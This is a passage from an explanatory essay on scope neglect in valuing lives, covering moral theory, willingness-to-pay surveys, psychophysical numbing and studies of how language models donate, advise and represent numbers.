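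Keeney proved that any utility function over deaths that favors equal risks must be risk-prone in this way. Such a function therefore conflicts with catastrophe aversion, the wish to avoid many deaths at once. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott put such choices to people in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), and most showed catastrophe aversion, though later studies have more often found the opposite.

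Keeney's result gives some support to a curve that flattens as deaths increase, but it doesn't determine how much the curve flattens, and whether it flattens or steepens depends on the situation. If two people will both die unless someone helps, the preference behind Keeney's result makes saving both worth more than twice as much as saving one. So the curve for lives saved steepens when a fixed group is in danger.

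Keeney's result also assumes that people's risks are independent, which Treich, Bernard and Rheinberger (2018) point out, in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, is often untrue of real catastrophes. If a single coin toss decides which of the two people dies, each faces a 50% risk, as fairness requires, and exactly one dies. A curve over the number of deaths gives this plan the same score as killing a named victim, since one person dies either way. Fairness therefore concerns how risk is spread among people, and a curve over the number of deaths is a poor way to represent it.

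### Adding people and saving people

In population ethics, some philosophers hold that people have diminishing marginal value. Hurka's *Value and population size* (1983) argued that a further person adds more value to a small population than to a large one. Sider's *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991) recounts Hurka's analogy with endangered species, whose last few members people go to great lengths to protect because so few remain.

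Hurka's view also avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of people with excellent lives. That conclusion follows if the value of a population is simply its total wellbeing, but on Hurka's view the value of larger numbers levels off.

Hurka's view concerns how many people there should be. Saving someone differs from creating someone, because only a person who already exists can lose something if nobody helps. Broome (2005) describes a common instinct that extending existing people's lives is good but that adding new people is not. The blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes Hurka's warning that principles about population need constraints, especially against killing existing people. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it neither supports nor refutes Hurka's view.

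On one standard reading, variable-value population ethics implies that each further rescue is worth as much as the first if it adds the same wellbeing. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, write the value of a population as average lifetime wellbeing multiplied by f(n), where n counts everyone who ever lives and f is concave. Saving an existing person lengthens a life but leaves n unchanged. If 1,000 rescues each add the same wellbeing, each raises the average, and so the population's value, by the same amount.

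A more generous reading counts only the people alive at a given time. Suppose the value of humanity is the logarithm of its current size, and 8 billion people will be alive even if a rescue fails. The first person saved adds about 1/8,000,000,000, and the thousandth adds about 1/8,000,000,999. The thousandth life counts less than the first by roughly one part in 8 million, which is far too little to explain visible flattening between 1 and 1,000 lives. This view would give ln(1 + N) only if just one other person were alive.

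A steeper curve over total population doesn't justify counting later lives saved for less. Sider describes a view on which, if everyone is equally well off, each additional person counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. For the thousandth life to count half as much as the first, that fraction would have to be about 0.9993. After 8 billion people, the value of a life would have halved some 8 million times, and saving anyone today would be worth practically nothing.

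Spears and Stefánsson use an argument like Rabin's about small bets to show that a plausible version has to be nearly straight. They ask readers to agree that adding one happy present-day professor to a vast and splendid future would not make the world worse. If so, f must flatten extremely slowly, losing only about one part in 2 billion of its slope between 1 and 1,000 additional people. On the calibrated view, it takes 1.3 trillion people to outweigh 10 billion who are each a hundred times better off. Simply adding up wellbeing gives 1 trillion, so the two views differ by only 30% even at that scale.

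James Hudson objected to diminishing value even for people who are created rather than saved, in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people* (1987). In Sider's reconstruction of the argument, the view implies that whether it is right to create a happy hermit depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Sider found a version of the view that avoids this example but did not endorse it because it has other problems. Diminishing value would be at least as strange for rescues. If historians raised their estimate of ancient Egypt's population, we would have to value pulling a child from a river slightly less.

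In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, Ng (1989) formulated a principle that dampens total wellbeing as the number of people grows. Although he was a leading developer of such views, he recommended the undampened total for impartial comparisons about future generations. He reserved the dampened version for cases where people may favor their own interests, and an AI model valuing strangers' lives has no such interests to protect.

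### When losses grow worse as they mount

Each further death can matter more as the number of deaths rises. If a town of 1,000 people loses ten, its clinic and water supply will probably keep running. If it loses 600, those services may fail, and some survivors may die as a result. Extinction is the extreme case. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing.

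The same pattern appears if the value of a population is a concave function of its size. If value is the natural logarithm of population, losing half of humanity lowers it by 0.69, losing 90% by 2.3 and losing 99% by 4.6. The larger the population, the less each additional person adds. When a group's survival is in doubt, the first survivors may therefore matter most, but only because a community or a species depends on them.

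Dickert and colleagues compare two curves that they consider morally defensible. In both, R is the size of the aid response, X is the response to one victim and N is the number of people at risk. The egalitarian curve is a straight line, R = X·N, based on the assumption that helping another person always costs the same. The other curve follows the same line up to a threshold T, beyond which the group's survival is in danger, and then becomes R = X·N^b with b greater than 1. The formula is best read as a rough description of concern that grows more steeply past the threshold, because taken literally it makes the response jump there. With T at 1,000 and b at 1.1, the response would roughly double when one more person was at risk.

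They contrast these curves with two that describe how people often respond. In one, concern grows with the number of victims raised to a power between 0 and 1, so each further victim adds less. In the other, concern shrinks as the number of victims rises. They also mention a defensible curve that can flatten. If a group needs a certain number of survivors to continue, value might rise sharply up to that number and then level off or drop. But a person rescued after the group is safe still keeps their own life, so the curve's slope should return to normal at that point rather than approach zero.

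Dickert and colleagues also asked 41 people in Vienna to distribute up to €5,000 in a village of 100 facing a food shortage. Participants could choose a straight line, a flattening curve or a falling one. The reported statistics imply that 31 chose the straight line, ten chose the flattening curve and nobody chose the falling one. Later, most preferred a project that saved 102 of 115 people to one that saved 105 of 247. The sample was small, and the preferred project had a much higher success rate while saving only three fewer people. Still, many people evidently endorse valuing each life equally but don't do so when they focus on the proportion saved.

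### How much flattening each view allows

The table compares the value of the thousandth life saved with that of the first, when everyone in danger faces the same loss.

| View | Value of the thousandth life |
|---|---|
| Harsanyi's sum with equal weights | Same as the first |
| Priority for the worse off | Same as the first |
| Limits on aggregation | No reason for a difference |
| Taurek's view | No single value curve |
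| Preference for equal risks | Lower or higher, depending on who is in danger |
| Indifference between 400 certain rescues and a coin toss for 1,000, on a power curve | About one-seventh |
| Logarithmic value of the current population | Lower by one part in 8 million |
| Threshold for a group's survival | Higher near the threshold, otherwise the same |
| ln(1 + N) | About 1/690 |

Of the moral views here, only strong risk aversion could produce a curve as flat as ln(1 + N). But risk aversion applies to gambles, and Zhou and Ackerman's scores came from choices between outcomes with no stated risk. It would not affect a rescuer's choice between saving 100 people for certain and saving 1,000 for certain.

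## What willingness to pay shows about the value of lives

Someone who values every life equally will still not offer 1,000 times as much money to save 1,000 people as to save one, because each further dollar is harder to give up. The first $100 might come out of restaurant meals and the last $100 out of the rent. Offers that level off as the number of people rises therefore don't show that the payer values each additional life less.

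Logarithmic utility makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a payer has wealth w, gets utility ln(w) from it, and values each life saved at v on the same scale. The most they would pay to save N people is the payment p that leaves them exactly as satisfied as if they had kept the money and saved nobody:

ln(w − p) + vN = ln(w)

Solving for p gives:

p = w(1 − e^(−vN))

The table shows the payments for someone with $1,000 who values each life at 0.001.

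| Lives saved | Value of the lives to the payer (vN) | Largest payment | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | $10 | $990 |
| 100 | 0.1 | $95 | $905 |
| 1,000 | 1 | $632 | $368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | $1,000 | 5 cents |

The value rises tenfold from each row to the next, but the last tenfold rise increases the payment by only 58%. The payment grows more slowly than the value only because each additional dollar given up matters more to the payer. An analyst who mistook payments for values would conclude that the last 9,000 people together mattered less to this payer than the first 1,000.

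An analyst who knows the payer's wealth and utility curve can calculate the value of the lives from the payment, using vN = −ln(1 − p/w). Payments of $95 and $632 then imply values of 0.1 and 1. The method becomes unreliable when the payer gives away almost everything. Payments of $999 and $999.90 differ by only 90 cents but imply values of about 6.9 and 9.2.

When the payment is a small share of wealth, the formula predicts that willingness to pay rises almost in proportion to the number saved. Someone who would give 1% of their wealth to save a group should give 1.99% to save a group twice as large. In the oil pond survey, people offered an average of $80 to protect 2,000 birds and $88 to protect 200,000. Under the formula, a household with $50,000 that offers $80 for 2,000 birds should offer about $7,400 for 200,000. The formula fits both survey averages only if the household owns about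 $88 in total.

Baron and Greene's experiments generally did not support the explanation that households give such answers because they set aside a small sum for good causes and treat it as all they have. A wildlife budget of $88 would, however, fit the two averages.

### How economists argued over flat payments

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a US government agency, had to write regulations for assessing the damage done by oil spills. It asked a panel of six experts, chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether surveys could measure the value people place on nature they never use.

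In the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted that people may offer less for each further increase in protection, but thought a very abrupt drop was usually unreasonable. If saving 2,000 birds is worth a substantial sum, diminishing value can explain a lower price for saving the next 2,000, but it is hard to see how it could make saving the next 198,000 worth nothing.

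The panel also argued that survey answers should at least be consistent with one another, because there is no market price to check them against. It listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would make a survey unreliable, but concluded that a well-run survey could give a court a starting point for assessing damages.

Economists call the resulting check a *scope test*. Researchers offer a smaller good to one group of people and a larger one to another, and the second group should be willing to pay more. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) set out the theory for nested goods, where the larger good includes the smaller one. For example, people should be willing to pay at least as much to clean up a whole province as to clean up one of its districts. Carson, who had led a survey of the spill's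 damage for the State of Alaska, stressed that the test concerns only the direction of the difference, not its size.

Carson gave two reasons why payments may grow slowly. One is the income effect, which the payment formula describes. People who have already paid for one cleanup have less money for another. The other is the substitution effect, since someone who can swim in one clean lake has less use for a second. Both effects make people pay less for a good that comes later in a list, so a researcher can't simply add up what people would pay for each lake on its own.

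Only the income effect clearly carries over to lives. Rescuing one person doesn't make rescuing another redundant, in the way that one clean lake can make a second redundant for a swimmer. Substitution between rescues makes sense only if the payer is buying something for themselves. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch proposed in 1992 that survey respondents are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing, which one good deed might provide almost as well as ten.

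Carson replied that motives matter little to economists as long as the person would really pay. This is a fair answer for predicting payments, but the motive matters a great deal when the aim is to learn how much someone values lives, because a payment made for moral satisfaction measures how much the person values that satisfaction rather than the lives.

Some apparent neglect of scope comes from how respondents understand the question. Carson gives the example of a habitat that shelters five endangered species. A researcher tells one group that buying the land will protect all five, and another that it will protect two. Members of the second group may offer the same amount because they assume the land will protect all five anyway, in which case their answer is correct for the good they think they are buying.

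Carson also reexamined the best-known early example, Kahneman's claim that Toronto residents would pay only slightly more to clean up every lake in Ontario than to clean up those in one small district. Kahneman had published a graph but no statistical test. Carson read the graph as showing that people would pay 50% more for the whole province. That difference would pass a scope test if the sample were large enough, but passing wouldn't show whether 50% is an adequate increase for so many more lakes.

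### Judging the size of the response

*Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) reviewed studies that had run scope tests. Only three, a small fraction of the total, gave a way to judge whether the response to scope was large enough.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, favored a stricter check, the *adding-up test*. It compares the price of a whole with the prices of its parts, where each further part is offered to people who already have the earlier parts and have paid for them:

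WTP(A) + WTP(B, given that A is provided and paid for) = WTP(A and B together)

The payer with $1,000 satisfies this equation. They would give $95 to save 100 people, then $537 of the remaining $905 to save another 900. The total is $632, the same amount they would give to save all 1,000 at once. If a researcher instead asked about the 900 as though the payer still had the full $1,000, the payer would offer $593, and the two payments would add up to $689. The payer is consistent, so the extra $57 comes from the researcher's failure to subtract the first payment.

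Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed the adding-up test. In 2015, Desvousges, Mathews and Train tested a new survey on water quality, offering each part as an addition to the earlier ones, and it failed too. The economist John Whitehead disputed the result in *A Comment on “An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality”* (2017), reporting that the same data passed under two of three other ways of estimating the payments. Whitehead (2024) conceded a mistake in that comment but kept its conclusions, and defended most of 11 other alleged mistakes as fairly standard practice.

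The adding-up test can expose incoherent payments, but even a clear pass would not show that someone values lives equally. A payer who valued N lives at ln(1 + N) would value the thousandth life less than the first but would still pass, because each step begins where the last one ended, so the steps must sum to the whole.

In *Testing the Internal Consistency of Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Diamond (1993) predicted how payments should change with the size of a rescue, based on exactly what varies between versions of a survey. Suppose a lake has 100 birds, and people value the flock at the square root of its size, so each further bird adds less. If all 100 are in danger, saving 25 is worth 5 and saving all of them is worth 10, so payments grow more slowly than the number of birds saved.

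Now suppose the rescue always succeeds and only the number of birds in danger varies. With 36 in danger, keeping the flock at 100 instead of letting it fall to 64 is worth 2. With 64 in danger, the rescue is worth 4, and with all 100 in danger, it is worth 10. Payments now rise faster than the number of birds saved, although people's feelings about birds haven't changed.

Diamond argued that the oil pond survey was of this latter kind, because the netting would save every bird that the ponds would otherwise kill. By his model, people should have offered more than 100 times as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000. The model leaves out income effects, though he said one could adjust for them. Carson objected that such predictions rest on strong assumptions that the goods in these surveys probably don't satisfy. That objection has some force for birds, since people may care about the survival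 of the species and hardly at all about the number of birds. If each life has the same value, the distinction between the two designs disappears and both curves are straight, apart from income effects.

Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, considered the adding-up test a flawed measure of whether a response is large enough to matter. He proposed *scope elasticity*, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when the quantity rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, payments grow in proportion to the quantity, and at 0 they don't grow at all. For larger changes in quantity, one can estimate the elasticity by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of payments by the logarithm of the ratio of quantities.

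In Chung (2025), participants watched a presentation about the Amazon rainforest on video or in virtual reality, then stated what they would pay for programs protecting 20% or 50% of it. The elasticity was 0.576 for video and 0.588 for virtual reality, so protecting two and a half times as much forest raised the stated payment by roughly 70%.

| Comparison | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|
| Payer with $1,000, from 10 to 100 lives | 0.98 |
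| Payer with $1,000, from 100 to 1,000 lives | 0.82 |
| Payer with $1,000, from 1,000 to 10,000 lives | 0.20 |
| Protecting 20% or 50% of the Amazon | about 0.58 |
| Protecting 2,000 or 200,000 birds | 0.02 |

The same payer, with the same concern for each life, has an elasticity of 0.98 over one range and 0.20 over another. A low elasticity is therefore evidence of neglect only if the payer could easily have afforded more. With logarithmic utility and equal concern for each unit, elasticity falls to 0.58 only once the payment reaches about 63% of the payer's wealth. Few people would give up that much for a distant forest, so something else probably explains most of the flattening in Chung's study. Diminishing value is a reasonable explanation, because half a rainforest may provide well over half of what people want from it. It would not justify equally small increases in modest payments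 for lives.

### Language models as donors

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on whether 16 language models favor individual victims over large groups. In Experiment 7, the prompt told each model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 children in Mali facing severe hunger.

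Across 2,492 responses, the average gift fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. A linear fit on the number of children explained 2% of the variation in gifts, and a linear fit on its logarithm explained 6%. The logarithm explained 33% of the variation for LLaMA 3 70B but none for Granite 3.3 8B or Qwen3-235B.

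Raiyan concludes from the better logarithmic fit that the models' response is concave, with compassion per additional victim declining toward zero. The comparison of fits is weak evidence for any particular shape. On a linear scale, the counts from 1 to 1,000 all lie within the lowest 0.04% of the range, so a straight-line fit depends almost entirely on the difference between the largest group and the rest. The gifts also fell as the number of children grew, most steeply among the smallest groups, whereas a concave value curve keeps rising as it flattens. If the gifts measured value, each additional hungry child would make the situation less worth helping.

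The experiment also assumes that a rational giver's response would be linear, or would at least rise with the number of victims. A linear response is impossible here because the model has only $5 to give. If it gave $3.29 for one child, it would have to give $32.90 for ten and almost $10 million for three million.

Even without the limit, there would be little reason for the gift to rise with the number in the prompt. That number is how many children are hungry, and it doesn't change how many meals the gift buys. If a dollar buys four meals, $3 buys 12 whether one child is hungry or three million are. A giver who values every child equally and weighs the meals against their cost will give the same amount each time. The prompt also says that donations will go to Southern Africa and Ethiopia, which don't include Mali.

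A flat line is therefore a sensible response, although Raiyan describes the flat lines of Granite and Qwen3-235B as total scale neglect. But a flat line doesn't prove good reasoning. In Raiyan's basic experiment, Granite gave the $5 maximum, or very nearly that, whatever the prompt described, so its answers can't show how it responds to numbers.

The falling average is harder to defend. The $5 limit can stop gifts from rising but can't make them fall, and the money is worth the same to the giver however many victims there are, so the diminishing marginal utility of money explains none of the decline. People may give less when there are more victims because a small gift then meets a smaller share of the need and seems less useful. Raiyan cites a 1997 study in which people judged a program that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk, though someone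 who values lives equally has no reason to make that judgment.

Both the number of victims and the way they were described may have contributed to the 91-cent fall in Experiment 7. In Raiyan's example, the single victim is a six-year-old named Amara, and the 100,000 are anonymous. Another experiment, about children who needed medical treatment, allows a rough check. When the prompt included no identifying details, the models gave an average of $3.33 for one child and $3.13 for a group of eight. A full personal description raised the gift for the single child by 26 cents.

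Raiyan also told the models to answer "as a person would". Some research finds that people's compassion begins to fade with the second victim, so a model that gave less to larger groups could be accurately predicting how people would give. Raiyan acknowledges that donating has no real cost for models and that it is unclear whether their answers reflect stable preferences.

Whatever the cause, the models as a group gave less when more children were hungry, although nothing in the prompts suggested that their money would do less good. A model that behaved this way when advising on grants would steer money away from the largest disasters. The prompts didn't mention other donors, though a giver might reasonably expect a huge crisis to attract so much government aid that $5 more would hardly matter.

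When Raiyan described all the sick children in detail, the average gift was $3.598 for one child and $3.594 for eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect". But a giver who cares equally about each child might well give the same amount in both cases. If treatment costs $500 per child, a gift of $3.60 pays for 0.72% of one child's treatment or 0.09% of the treatment of each of eight children, which is the same amount of treatment overall. The gift to the group would do more good only if treating eight children cost less than eight times as much as treating one, and the prompts gave no costs.

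### Language models as advisers

Alexander and Kling varied how much each payment would buy and included prices far above $5. They took their water-quality questions from a survey of American households that Vossler and colleagues published in 2023. Each model ended its advice with a yes-or-no vote.

The survey graded water quality from Level 1, its natural state, to Level 6, extreme degradation. One policy improved every area by one level. Another raised every area below Level 3 to Level 3. A third raised every area below Level 2 to Level 2, which delivers everything the Level 3 policy does and more. Each policy could apply to the household's local watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or a region about 25 times larger that included the household's home. Alexander and Kling combined these nine scenarios with three household incomes and ten yearly taxes from $20 to $3,000. They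 asked each of six models to vote ten times on every combination, for 16,200 votes in all. They defined a model's willingness to pay as the lowest tax at which fewer than half its votes were yes.

Two models had no usable willingness to pay in most scenarios because they usually voted yes even at high prices, so those answers can't be used to test for scope neglect. With a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the first round of the study, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87% of the time at that price.

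When Alexander and Kling asked Haiku directly for the highest acceptable tax, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that version was richer. The NOAA panel had recommended yes-or-no votes because it expected open-ended answers to be erratic, but for the weakest models here, the votes were less informative than the open-ended answers. A general tendency to answer yes could be part of the problem. Alexander and Kling had not yet tested for this by reversing the order of the options.

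Every model except Haiku passed the nested test, which requires a price for the Level 2 policy at least as high as the price for the Level 3 policy it contains, and Haiku's one violation was small enough to be noise. In all 33 usable comparisons, the models also priced the distant watershed below the local one. Most violations were in the regional test, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o often priced a policy lower for the whole region than for the local watershed. When Alexander and Kling fitted a curve to the votes, GPT-4o's reversals were no longer statistically significant, but one of Sonnet 4.5's was. For a household with an income of $35,000, Sonnet 4.5 valued the Level 3 policy at $1,620 a year in the local watershed and $919 across the whole region.

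If the tax were $1,200, Sonnet 4.5 would usually advise a household to accept the local cleanup and reject the regional one, even though the regional policy costs the same and provides the same local improvement plus cleaner water everywhere else. Neither a preference for nearby rivers nor a tight budget could justify this. A survey respondent might answer this way out of attachment to local causes, but following the advice would leave the household worse off unless it objected to clean water elsewhere.

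Only two models passed, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but the sizes of their responses are less impressive. The table shows the fitted yearly value of improving water by one level for a household with an income of $75,000.

| Source of the estimate | Local watershed | Whole region | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | +27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | +27% |
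| Human respondents | $316 | $300 | −5% |

A 27% rise for a region 25 times larger corresponds to a scope elasticity of about 0.07. The human respondents showed a small drop instead of a rise, although sampling error could account for it and the watersheds they lived in varied in size.

Income effects explain very little of this flattening. Sonnet 5 valued the distant watershed at $462. If the region consisted of the local watershed and 24 distant ones, their separate values would total about $12,200. Applying the payment formula to an income of $75,000 reduces this to about $11,300, still nearly eight times the $1,463 that Sonnet 5 would have the household pay for the whole region.

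The remaining gap could be sensible, since a household may care very little about rivers it will never visit, and may care less about cleaning the rest once several are clean. The gap could also mean that the model hardly took the size of the region into account. The votes don't show which explanation is right, because the value of cleaning more rivers could quite plausibly diminish. If a model showed the same gap when advising a donor on how many strangers to rescue, it couldn't be justified by how far away the strangers are or how many others have already been rescued.

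## How compressed perception of numbers produces scope neglect

A donor with unlimited money who cares equally about every stranger could still offer almost the same amount to save 2,000 lives as to save 200,000, if the difference between the two numbers seems small to them. This kind of scope neglect doesn't depend on the value of what is being counted, so it should flatten the value curve for pencils as readily as the one for lives.

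### From Weber's law to a logarithmic scale

In the 1830s the German physiologist Ernst Weber found that people notice changes in proportion to what is already there. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 120 grams would need about 200 extra grams to notice a change from one kilogram. *Weber's law* states that the smallest noticeable change ΔS is a fixed fraction k of the stimulus S:

ΔS = k · S

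In 1860 Gustav Fechner added the assumption that every just-noticeable change feels equally large. The felt distance between a starting point S₀ and a larger stimulus S is then the number of noticeable steps, m, between them:

m = ln(S/S₀) / ln(1 + k)

If k is 0.2, there are about 12.6 steps from 10 to 100 and another 12.6 from 100 to 1,000, so a rescuer who valued lives by these steps would treat the two increases alike.

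Fechner's assumption is open to doubt, because two changes can be equally easy to notice without feeling equally large. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later found that the felt size of a stimulus usually fits a power curve better than a logarithm. In some studies of brightness, the exponent is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. The exponent ρ in Marks and Vollberg's ratings of money works the same way.

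Written numbers differ from lights and weights because anyone who reads "200,000" can work out that it is 100 times 2,000. The compression may instead be in the quick impression of size, or in the feeling that follows it. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes earlier experiments in which people's impressions of death tolls from wars grew with an exponent of 0.32, so that a war with nine times as many deaths seemed only about twice as large. When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, the exponent rose to 0.99, which is almost a straight line and which a fixed limit on perception would not explain.

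### Refugee camps and research grants

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues used the term *psychophysical numbing* for people's declining sensitivity to lives as the number in danger grows. In their first study, 54 students imagined being a government official choosing between programs of similar cost. Two of the programs would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each refugee program with domestic programs for roads and jobs, but never compared the two refugee programs with each other. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favor the refugees, the small-camp program averaged 0.45 and the large-camp program −0.20.

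In the second study, 162 students judged camps one at a time. A water-purification plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day in any camp, which was 45% of those in need in a small camp and 2% in a large one. The students rated the plane's benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. These ratings exclude the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. When judging a small camp, students chose to send the plane 93% of the time, compared with 59% for a large camp.

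In the third study, 165 students stated how many lives a medical treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Among them, the median minimum was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year and 100,000 for one with 290,000. These answers imply a value of about $1,111 per life in the first case and $100 in the second. Another 28% gave the same minimum for every disease, with a median of only 100 lives.

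The same students then ranked three treatments, this time with the expected number of survivors stated and all the figures side by side. More than 60% ranked the treatments by how many lives they saved, and about 16% by the proportion saved. The second task changed both the information and the layout, so it doesn't show which change affected the students' answers.

These studies don't directly measure how value grows with the number of people saved. Both cholera programs saved 4,500 people, so compressing that number would lower the value of both programs equally. Compression can explain the preference for small camps only if people judge the fall in the death toll on a compressed scale. On a logarithmic scale, cutting deaths from 2,000 to 1,000 is about 68 times as large a change as cutting them from 99,000 to 98,000, although both cuts save 1,000 people.

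A simpler explanation is that the students responded to the proportion rescued. In the second study, some camps already had most of their clean water and others had almost none. If the students had judged unmet need on a logarithmic scale, they would have valued the plane more than three times as much in the better-supplied small camps, and about 16 times as much in the better-supplied large ones, but the ratings rose only from 5.27 to 5.73. A nine-point scale could hide part of such a difference, but the explanation based on proportions fits the results better.

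In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both replications of the second study found numbing again, but all three replications of the first found the reverse, with people preferring the program that saved a smaller proportion of those in danger. Whether people undervalue lives in large disasters therefore seems to depend on how researchers ask, including whether people judge each rescue alone or compare it with another program.

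There is some evidence that the preference for high proportions is a lapse rather than a considered value. According to *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, people who would rather save 10 out of 10 lives than 11 out of 100 tend to answer faster and do worse on a test of numeracy. Choosing the higher proportion was associated with poorer reasoning only when it meant saving fewer people.

### Feelings and typical images

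The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the numbing studies, attributes scope neglect to feelings rather than poor arithmetic. *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) starts from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, in which each additional gain or loss matters less the further it is from a reference point. When the theory is applied to rescues, the first life saved matters a great deal, but saving 88 people feels no different from saving 87 if someone considers the two separately. Slovic compares this to a whisper that can be heard in a quiet room but not in a noisy one.

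Slovic recalls telling Tversky "This is terrible" when he first saw the curve. He thinks the value of saving lives should rise in a straight line, or more steeply when a whole group is close to extinction. He calls the pattern "diminishing marginal value", but only the observer's feeling diminishes, since the 88th person has as much to lose as the first.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) give a different explanation in *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues*. They argue that people judge a large set by imagining a typical member, so the number may hardly affect the judgment. The survey about oil ponds probably made respondents picture an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. Their feelings about that bird then determined how much they offered to pay, whether the survey mentioned 2,000 birds or 200,000.

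If people perceive numbers on a compressed scale, the amount they offer should keep rising with quantity but more and more slowly, whereas judging by a typical image alone should keep it flat. Many survey results fall between the two. Kahneman and colleagues cite one survey in which people in Britain offered 29% more to prevent three times as many road injuries, a scope elasticity of about 0.23. In another, residents of four western US states offered 28% more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect just one, an elasticity of about 0.06.

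Kahneman and colleagues propose an explanation for such small increases: people who notice the number treat it as one more feature and add its effect to their feelings about the image. In one experiment, people divided money between a general environmental fund and an animal species whose population had fallen. A larger fall raised contributions by about the same amount for popular and unpopular species. If people had multiplied the loss by how much they cared about each animal, the larger fall would have raised contributions more for the popular ones.

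Kahneman and colleagues also point out that 20,000 and 200,000 dead birds seem very different only when people see both numbers. Showing someone a range of quantities draws their attention to quantity and gives them a standard for judging whether a number is high or low. But the researchers warn that a person who responds to quantity in such an experiment may still ignore it elsewhere.

### Numbers inside language models

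A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, represents text as long lists of numbers called hidden states, which change from layer to layer. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether these hidden states follow Weber's law. Cacioli gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B sentences containing 26 different numbers from 1 to 1,000 and measured how far apart the hidden states were for each pair of numbers.

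If a model spaced numbers evenly, 100 and 200 would be ten times as far apart as 10 and 20, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two distances would be equal. The logarithmic pattern fitted better in all 16 layers that Cacioli chose for the main test, in both models. In Llama's best layers, it explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distances, compared with 14% to 32% for even spacing. The pattern was just as strong in a version of Llama without instruction training, so it probably comes from the text that the model first learned from. Small numbers are far more common than large ones in such text, which may lead a model to represent small numbers in finer detail. Cacioli did not test this by changing the training text.

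Whether this compression affects behavior is less clear. Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities was larger when the wording made them hard to compare, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when one quantity was 5% larger and 89% of the time when it was three times as large, much as Weber's law predicts. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference, although its hidden states also represented numbers logarithmically. When the numbers were written in ordinary digits, Llama was right 99.9% of the time.

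Cacioli also altered the hidden states to test whether the models used them. In an early layer of Llama, pushing the hidden state toward a larger number shifted the model's answers about four times as much as a push in a random direction, though the shift was under 3 percentage points. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the push had barely more effect than a random one. The layers with the clearest compression may therefore contribute little to comparing numbers. But the test covered only one direction of change, and a model could use the same information in a more complicated way.

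*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) reports results that are compatible with Cacioli's. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of the values in a model's hidden state. The probes worked well on addition problems with numbers of up to ten digits, but they predicted the logarithm of each number because the raw values covered too wide a range. "Linearly" in the title refers to the weighted sum and does not imply that models space numbers evenly.

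*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) provides better evidence against a purely logarithmic scale. Throughout the network, its probes accurately predicted the actual difference between successive numbers in a sequence, without taking a logarithm. This still doesn't rule out compression, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a narrow range, and a probe that combines thousands of values can straighten a curve.

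A model that represents numbers in compressed form can still compare them exactly. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found that linear probes could recover the logarithms of numbers from several small models. The recovered values were too imprecise to show which of two numbers was larger if they differed by less than about 15%. Yet the models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. When the notation was mixed, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580, they were right only 50% to 70% of the time.

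None of these studies tested how models value things. But even the small models can easily tell 100 from 1,000 in ordinary digits, so if a model rates saving 1,000 people barely above saving 100, the scope neglect probably arises when it turns the numbers into a judgment, not because it confuses them.

### Ratings that straighten when models compare

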